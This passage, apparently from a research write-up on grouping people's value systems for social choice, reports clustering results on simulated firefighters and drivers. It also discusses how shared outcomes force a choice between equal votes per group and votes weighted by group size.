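The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, which is close to the true number, but only four to six groups of drivers. Its most similar groups disagreed on fewer than 5% of comparisons, so some of the divisions made little practical difference. As in the earlier simulations, the agents combined their values exactly as the method assumes.

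Separate value systems work well when each group can have its own outcome, as when a travel app offers a fast route to business travellers and a cheap one to shoppers. But a border can't be open for one group of citizens and controlled for another if they all use the same arrivals hall. When the outcome must be shared, grouping still reduces the number of orders to combine, from 388 to three in the Swiss case, but the society has to decide how much each group counts. If every group has one vote, the 38 people who care most about cost have as much influence as the 262 who care most about comfort. If votes follow group size, the comfort group has a majority and decides every question.
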